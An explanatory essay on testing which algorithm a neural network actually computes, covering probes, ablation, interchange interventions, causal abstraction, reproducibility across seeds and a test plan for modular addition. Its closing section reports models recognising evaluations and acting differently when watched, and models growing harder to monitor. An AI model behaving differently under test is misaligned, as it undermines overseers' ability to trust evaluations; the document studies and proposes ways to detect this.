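A model that gives good answers on every available test may still compute them in a way its developers did not intend. To find out, researchers need situations in which the intended algorithm and its rivals would lead to different results. One procedure is:

1. Write down the intended algorithm and every plausible rival, step by step.
2. Work out where they differ. They may give different answers to unusual inputs, pass through different intermediate results, or respond differently when someone changes the network's activations.
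3. Before training, choose the tests and decide which result would count against the intended algorithm.
4. Train many networks with different seeds, along with control networks, and report every outcome.

Li and colleagues took the first two steps when they derived the signatures of four permutation algorithms before examining their models. The third step seems less common, but Ootani (2026) took it in *Small Enough to Know Everything*. Three patterns had appeared in networks with about 12,000 weights. Before training new networks with up to 50 million weights, Ootani fixed what would confirm each pattern. Two held at every size. The third, that a moderate amount of weight decay works best, did not reappear even in the smallest networks when they started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. If Ootani had chosen the criteria after seeing the results, Ootani could easily have found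 some that all three patterns met.

### What each kind of evidence can exclude

| Evidence | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on held-out inputs | Pure memorisation | Any rule that is right on those inputs |
| Accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, such as longer numbers | Rules that work only in the training range | Different rules that are right in both ranges |
| Probes | Algorithms whose intermediate results the probe should be able to read but cannot | Whether the network uses what the probe reads |
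| Ablation (removing a component) | Algorithms that need the component, if accuracy survives without it | What the component does, if accuracy drops |
| Activation patching | Algorithms that predict a different answer after the change | Algorithms that predict the same answer |
| Replacing the network with the proposed algorithm | Descriptions that fail to reproduce the network's answers | Other descriptions that reproduce them equally well |

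Even test accuracy, the simplest of these measures, can mislead when it is the best of many checks. Ootani calculated the highest accuracy any learner could expect on some test sets for addition modulo 10. When training left out every sum with a particular first number, the limit was 71 per cent, under Ootani's assumptions about what a learner can infer from the remaining sums. None of 144 networks significantly exceeded its limit at the end of training, but four seemed to when Ootani used each network's best accuracy across about 150 checks. With only 30 test sums and so many checks, a network will sometimes score well by luck.

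A probe can find information that has no effect on a network's output, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) showed with a network they constructed in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. Fourier spikes in number embeddings are even weaker evidence, because a linear probe may not be able to read any remainder from them. The inductive bias probe used on planetary orbits instead measures what a network draws on when it learns a new task.

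### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues proposed a stricter test based on causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if each of its intermediate results corresponds to some part of the network's activations, and changing that part has the same effect on the answer as changing the intermediate result. Researchers test this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They run the network on two inputs, copy the relevant activations from one run into the other, and compare the new answer with the exact answer the algorithm gives when the corresponding intermediate result is swapped.

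Their example is a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. One hypothesis is that it first computes a + b, stores the result at a certain location, and then adds c. For the input 1, 2, 3 the network answers 6. The researcher runs this input again but replaces the activations at that location with those from the input 4, 5, 6. If the hypothesis is right, the network should answer 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, which is not the correct answer for either input.

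An answer of 12 would not settle the matter, though. Each number in the second input is 3 larger than its counterpart in the first, so copying any two of them gives 12. With 4, 9, 5 as the second input, every possibility leads to a different answer:

| What the location holds | Answer after copying from 4, 5, 6 | Answer after copying from 4, 9, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the answer | 6 | 6 |
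| a | 9 | 9 |
| b | 9 | 13 |
| c | 9 | 8 |
| a + b | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 11 |
| b + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 18 |

An answer of 16 is still ambiguous, because the location could hold 4 and 9 separately instead of their sum. To rule this out, researchers have to check whether they can still swap *a* alone within that location. If they can, the network has not yet merged the two numbers.

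Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) measured it in a GPT-2-small they had fine-tuned to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without errors. They searched each of the 12 layers for 256 directions in the activations that behaved like a given intermediate result.

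Up to layer 4, the researchers could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network had not yet added anything. By layer 11, only the complete sum was left. In the layers between, a + b fitted better than the other two pairs, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and has access to a, but not c, when it reaches b. But no partial sum fitted perfectly, so a + b is only part of the explanation. The researchers concluded that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs.

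The hypothesis that the activations contain the complete sum got a perfect score in every layer, including those where no addition had taken place. This happened because copying everything the answer depends on always reproduces the answer. A perfect score is informative only if the hypothesis could have failed, so the hypothesis must be about an intermediate result that leaves some of the work to later steps.

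### Training a network to pass the test

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. The developer chooses an algorithm and decides which part of the network should hold each intermediate result. Training then minimises:

loss = Σ over pairs of inputs of error(network's answer after the swap, algorithm's answer after the same swap)

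If this loss is zero for every pair, the algorithm is guaranteed to be a causal abstraction of the network. Developers can combine this loss with the ordinary training loss. Besides supplying a representation, the method specifies how the network should use it.

A tiny network shows what this adds to ordinary accuracy. It receives x and y, each 0 or 1, and has to output "true" only if both are 1. It computes two values:

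h₁ = 0.45x + 0.05y and h₂ = 0.05x + 0.5y

The network outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. Only x = y = 1 achieves this, with a total of 1.05, so the network is right on every input. In the intended algorithm, h₁ stands for x and h₂ for y. If we take h₁ from the input (1, 0) and h₂ from the input (0, 1), both should stand for 1, and the algorithm predicts "true". But the total is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". This happens because h₁ also depends slightly on y, and h₂ slightly on x, and the total exceeds 1 only with these small contributions. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, which gives an interchange accuracy of 81.25 per cent. A single training update on one such swap corrected all six without changing any of the ordinary answers.

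In a larger experiment, the input was a grid of four handwritten digits. The digit at the top left determined which of the other three was the answer. In the test images, digits appeared in positions they had never occupied in training. The table shows results on these images, in per cent.

| Training | Accuracy | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary, plus making each digit readable by a linear classifier | 0.0 | 20.5 |
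| Ordinary, plus images made by exchanging digits | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.9 | 94.9 |
| The same, without swaps between different positions | 0.1 | 16.9 |

Making the digits readable did not help, which is further evidence that a network doesn't necessarily use what a probe can read. The last row suggests that the full method worked because swaps between positions teach the network that a 7 means the same thing wherever it appears. The additional images had much the same effect.

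On a language task in the same paper, however, additional examples led to perfect accuracy but low interchange accuracy. Interchange intervention training brought both measures close to 100 per cent when it targeted layer 6 or later. Correct behaviour on difficult test sentences was therefore not enough to show that the network had the intended structure.

Passing a swap test is weaker evidence that a network uses the algorithm if the network was trained to pass it. When an ordinary network passes, the best explanation may be that it already works as the algorithm describes. A network that passes after interchange intervention training may instead have learned only to respond correctly to swaps. Swaps can create combinations of activations that no real input produces, so a network could in principle learn to handle these cases while processing normal inputs in some other way. As with other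 internal measurements, developers should therefore keep some tests out of training, such as swaps of other intermediate results and ablations.

### How a perfect fit can be empty

Intermediate results rarely occupy a neat set of neurons. Researchers therefore apply a reversible map to the activations first, swap part of the result and convert it back. Most use a rotation, which can only pick out directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, researchers can align almost any network with almost any algorithm for the same task. The proof makes five assumptions:

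- One can list the possible inputs one by one, as is the case for text.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- Every layer can lead to every possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends heavily on the second assumption. If every input leaves a unique trace in the network, a sufficiently flexible map can use that trace to identify the input, look up what the algorithm would do with it, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The map is then carrying out the algorithm, and the network only supplies the trace.

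Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen even without the fifth assumption. They used Pythia models with random weights, which cannot correctly complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went out, and Ben gave a drink to", where the answer is Anna. With a flexible map, interchange accuracy still reached 100 per cent.

In their experiments, the flexible map failed on test sentences with names that weren't in the data used to fit it, so researchers should fit the map on some inputs and test it on quite different ones. Linear maps followed the model's progress more closely, approaching a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. But they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so using a linear map doesn't guarantee a reliable result either. A sensible control is to run the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network scores as well as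 the trained one, the score isn't evidence of what training produced.

More than one explanation can fit even without such flexible maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to calculate XOR, including "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

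The network was small enough for the team to check every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that could each compute XOR perfectly on their own, and the neurons in each could be interpreted consistently in about 536 ways on average. They also tested two rival algorithms with interchange interventions and found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. Larger networks allowed far more explanations. Networks that had to compute several logical functions at once allowed fewer, although the decline levelled off after four functions.

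XOR is an extreme case because it has only four inputs, which leaves few chances to rule out a wrong explanation. Addition modulo 97 has 9,409 pairs of numbers and about 88 million ways to choose two of those pairs for a swap. Testing many swaps should rule out many explanations that fit by accident, but it can't distinguish algorithms that predict the same result for every swap. Méloux and colleagues note that a unique explanation may be unnecessary if the goal is only to predict or control a network. It is also unnecessary for deciding between two named algorithms, which takes at least one test where their predictions differ.

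### Replacing the network with the proposed algorithm

A researcher can also build the proposed algorithm from parts of the trained network and see whether it still works. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (March 2026) did this for networks with one hidden layer of 256 neurons, trained on addition modulo 97. In the hardest condition, 30 per cent of the training examples had wrong answers, and the networks got 0.40 per cent of unseen pairs right.

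Each neuron has one set of weights for the first number, one for the second and one for the possible answers. The procedure finds the strongest wave in each set and records its phase and the neuron's frequency. It then replaces the real weights with ideal waves of the same frequency and phases, using square waves, which jump between two values, for the inputs and cosines for the outputs. The resulting networks were right on 95.8 per cent of unseen pairs, averaged over 15 seeds. The same procedure applied to random weights gave about 1 per cent accuracy, which is chance, so the useful phases must have come from training.

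The replacement shows that the original networks contained most of the information the algorithm needs, but not that they were running it. Their answers were almost all wrong, so something else in the weights, presumably the memorised examples, dominated the output. The replacement removed that interference and also supplied clean waves of equal height. To show that a network uses the algorithm, the replacement would have to reproduce the network's own scores, including its mistakes.

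High accuracy also didn't show which wave shape the weights followed. For networks trained without wrong answers, replacements with cosine waves at the input scored 99.96 per cent and those with square waves scored 99.92 per cent, although the real weights were clearly closer to square waves. The test was more informative when the replacements failed. Networks that used a different activation function, tanh, answered 99.6 per cent of unseen pairs correctly, but their replacements scored only 0.8 per cent. In the other networks, the output phase was the sum of the two input phases, but in the tanh networks it was often half a turn away from that sum, so the proposed description was wrong for them.

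### Repeating the experiment

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, July 2026) shows that a single run can establish little. Ootani trained a transformer with 11,856 weights on addition modulo 10, using 300 seeds on one processor thread and then the same seeds on four. The number of threads affects only the order in which the computer adds long lists of numbers. Because computers round each intermediate result, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) can differ in the last decimal place.

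This tiny difference changed the outcome for 49 of the 300 seeds. Some networks generalised only on one thread and others only on four, so the totals were similar, at 74 and 81 successes. Switching from a standard processor to a graphics processor changed 19 of 100 outcomes, but the totals were 86 and 85. Chance differences between seeds explain an earlier comparison in which graphics processors appeared to suppress generalisation, with a success rate of 45 per cent against 95 per cent on standard processors.

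The exact number of changed outcomes is uncertain because the study counted a network as successful if its accuracy ever reached 70 per cent, a kind of peak measure that Ootani's later paper warns against. With thresholds between 60 and 80 per cent, changing the thread count altered between 45 and 62 outcomes. Whatever the figure, researchers should report success rates over many seeds, keep the hardware and software settings fixed, and compare conditions seed by seed.

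The study also looked for the circle that number embeddings form in larger networks, but did not find it. Across 42 networks for each of two moduli, those whose embeddings were closer to a few clean waves were no more likely to generalise. In the networks that generalised, the scores did repeat regularly across the table of sums, but this happens in any network that adds correctly, because the table itself repeats. Requiring the circle as a sign of a generalising solution would therefore have ruled out networks that had found one.

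### A test plan for Fourier embeddings

Suppose a developer gives a small transformer fixed Fourier features for the numbers 0 to 96 and wants it to learn the Clock algorithm. The main alternatives are memorisation and the Pizza algorithm. Before training, the developer holds out every pair that contains one of five chosen numbers, along with some other pairs, each in both orders. The Fourier features give the five missing numbers' places on each circle, information that arbitrary symbols would not provide.

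The main measurement is the strength of each circle's wave in the network's scores for the 97 possible answers. For the circle with frequency 1, this strength should be the same for every pair (a, b) if the network uses the Clock algorithm. If it uses the Pizza algorithm, the strength should be proportional to |cos(π(a − b)/97)|. For example, 36 + 36 and 60 + 12 both equal 72, but this factor is 1 for the first pair and about 0.016 for the second.

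| Test | Clock | Pizza | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a number missing from training | Correct | Correct | Mostly wrong |
| Positions between whole numbers, such as 60.5 + 49.5 | 13 | 13 | No reliable answer |
| Strength of the frequency-1 wave for 60 + 12 compared with 36 + 36 | The same | About 60 times weaker | No regular pattern |
| Copying the combined state for frequency 1 from 36 + 36 into 60 + 12 | No change | Wave becomes about 60 times stronger | No regular pattern |

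The first two tests can provide evidence against memorisation, but only the last two distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. Unlike the comparison of strengths, the swap shows where the dependence on a − b enters the computation. Copying the complete combined state between pairs with different sums would not distinguish the two algorithms, because under either one the network would give the other pair's answer.

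Real networks will not match these formulas exactly, so the developer needs thresholds. A good way to set them is to build one Clock and one Pizza network by hand and check that the tests distinguish them. The developer could count a run against the Clock if the swap more than doubles the strength of the wave, or if the wave for 60 + 12 is less than half as strong as for 36 + 36. The developer should repeat both tests on every circle the network uses, with pairs that are nearly opposite on that circle, because a network may combine different circles in different ways. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance can serve as additional checks.

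A network that doesn't match the Pizza's predictions is not necessarily using the Clock. If its wave strengths follow neither formula, it is using a third method, which also counts against the intended algorithm. If the developer cannot find activations that hold the combined state, the swap test is inconclusive.

Two control groups would show what the embeddings contributed. One receives one-hot inputs. The other receives the same Fourier features assigned to the wrong numbers, so the values are equally large and varied but no longer fit addition. With 20 seeds per group, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level, even if every network passes. Lowering that limit to 5 per cent would take about 60 networks with no failures.

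### What is missing for language models

This plan requires formulas for both the intended algorithm and its main rival, and nobody has written down either for most of what language models do. Developers may want a model to produce honest advice by representing what is true and reporting it, but they cannot specify the intermediate results precisely enough to predict the answer after a swap. They also cannot list all possible inputs, so they can only sample the cases where two algorithms might differ.

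A model may also recognise a behavioural test. If it then acts differently, good results may reveal little about the computation it uses elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts. The post criticises Anthropic for not reporting how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Developers can also monitor models in normal use, but several of the properties that make this possible are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

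Developers could still test narrower claims that they can write down, such as the claim that a model's decision to refuse a request does not depend on whether it represents the conversation as a test. They could look for the activations that encode this representation and copy them from a conversation the model represents as a test into one it represents as real use. If the claim is true, the decision should stay the same. A changed decision would count against the claim, but an unchanged one may only mean that the developers copied the wrong activations. They would first have to show that the same swap changes something it should change, such as the model's answer when asked whether it is in a test.
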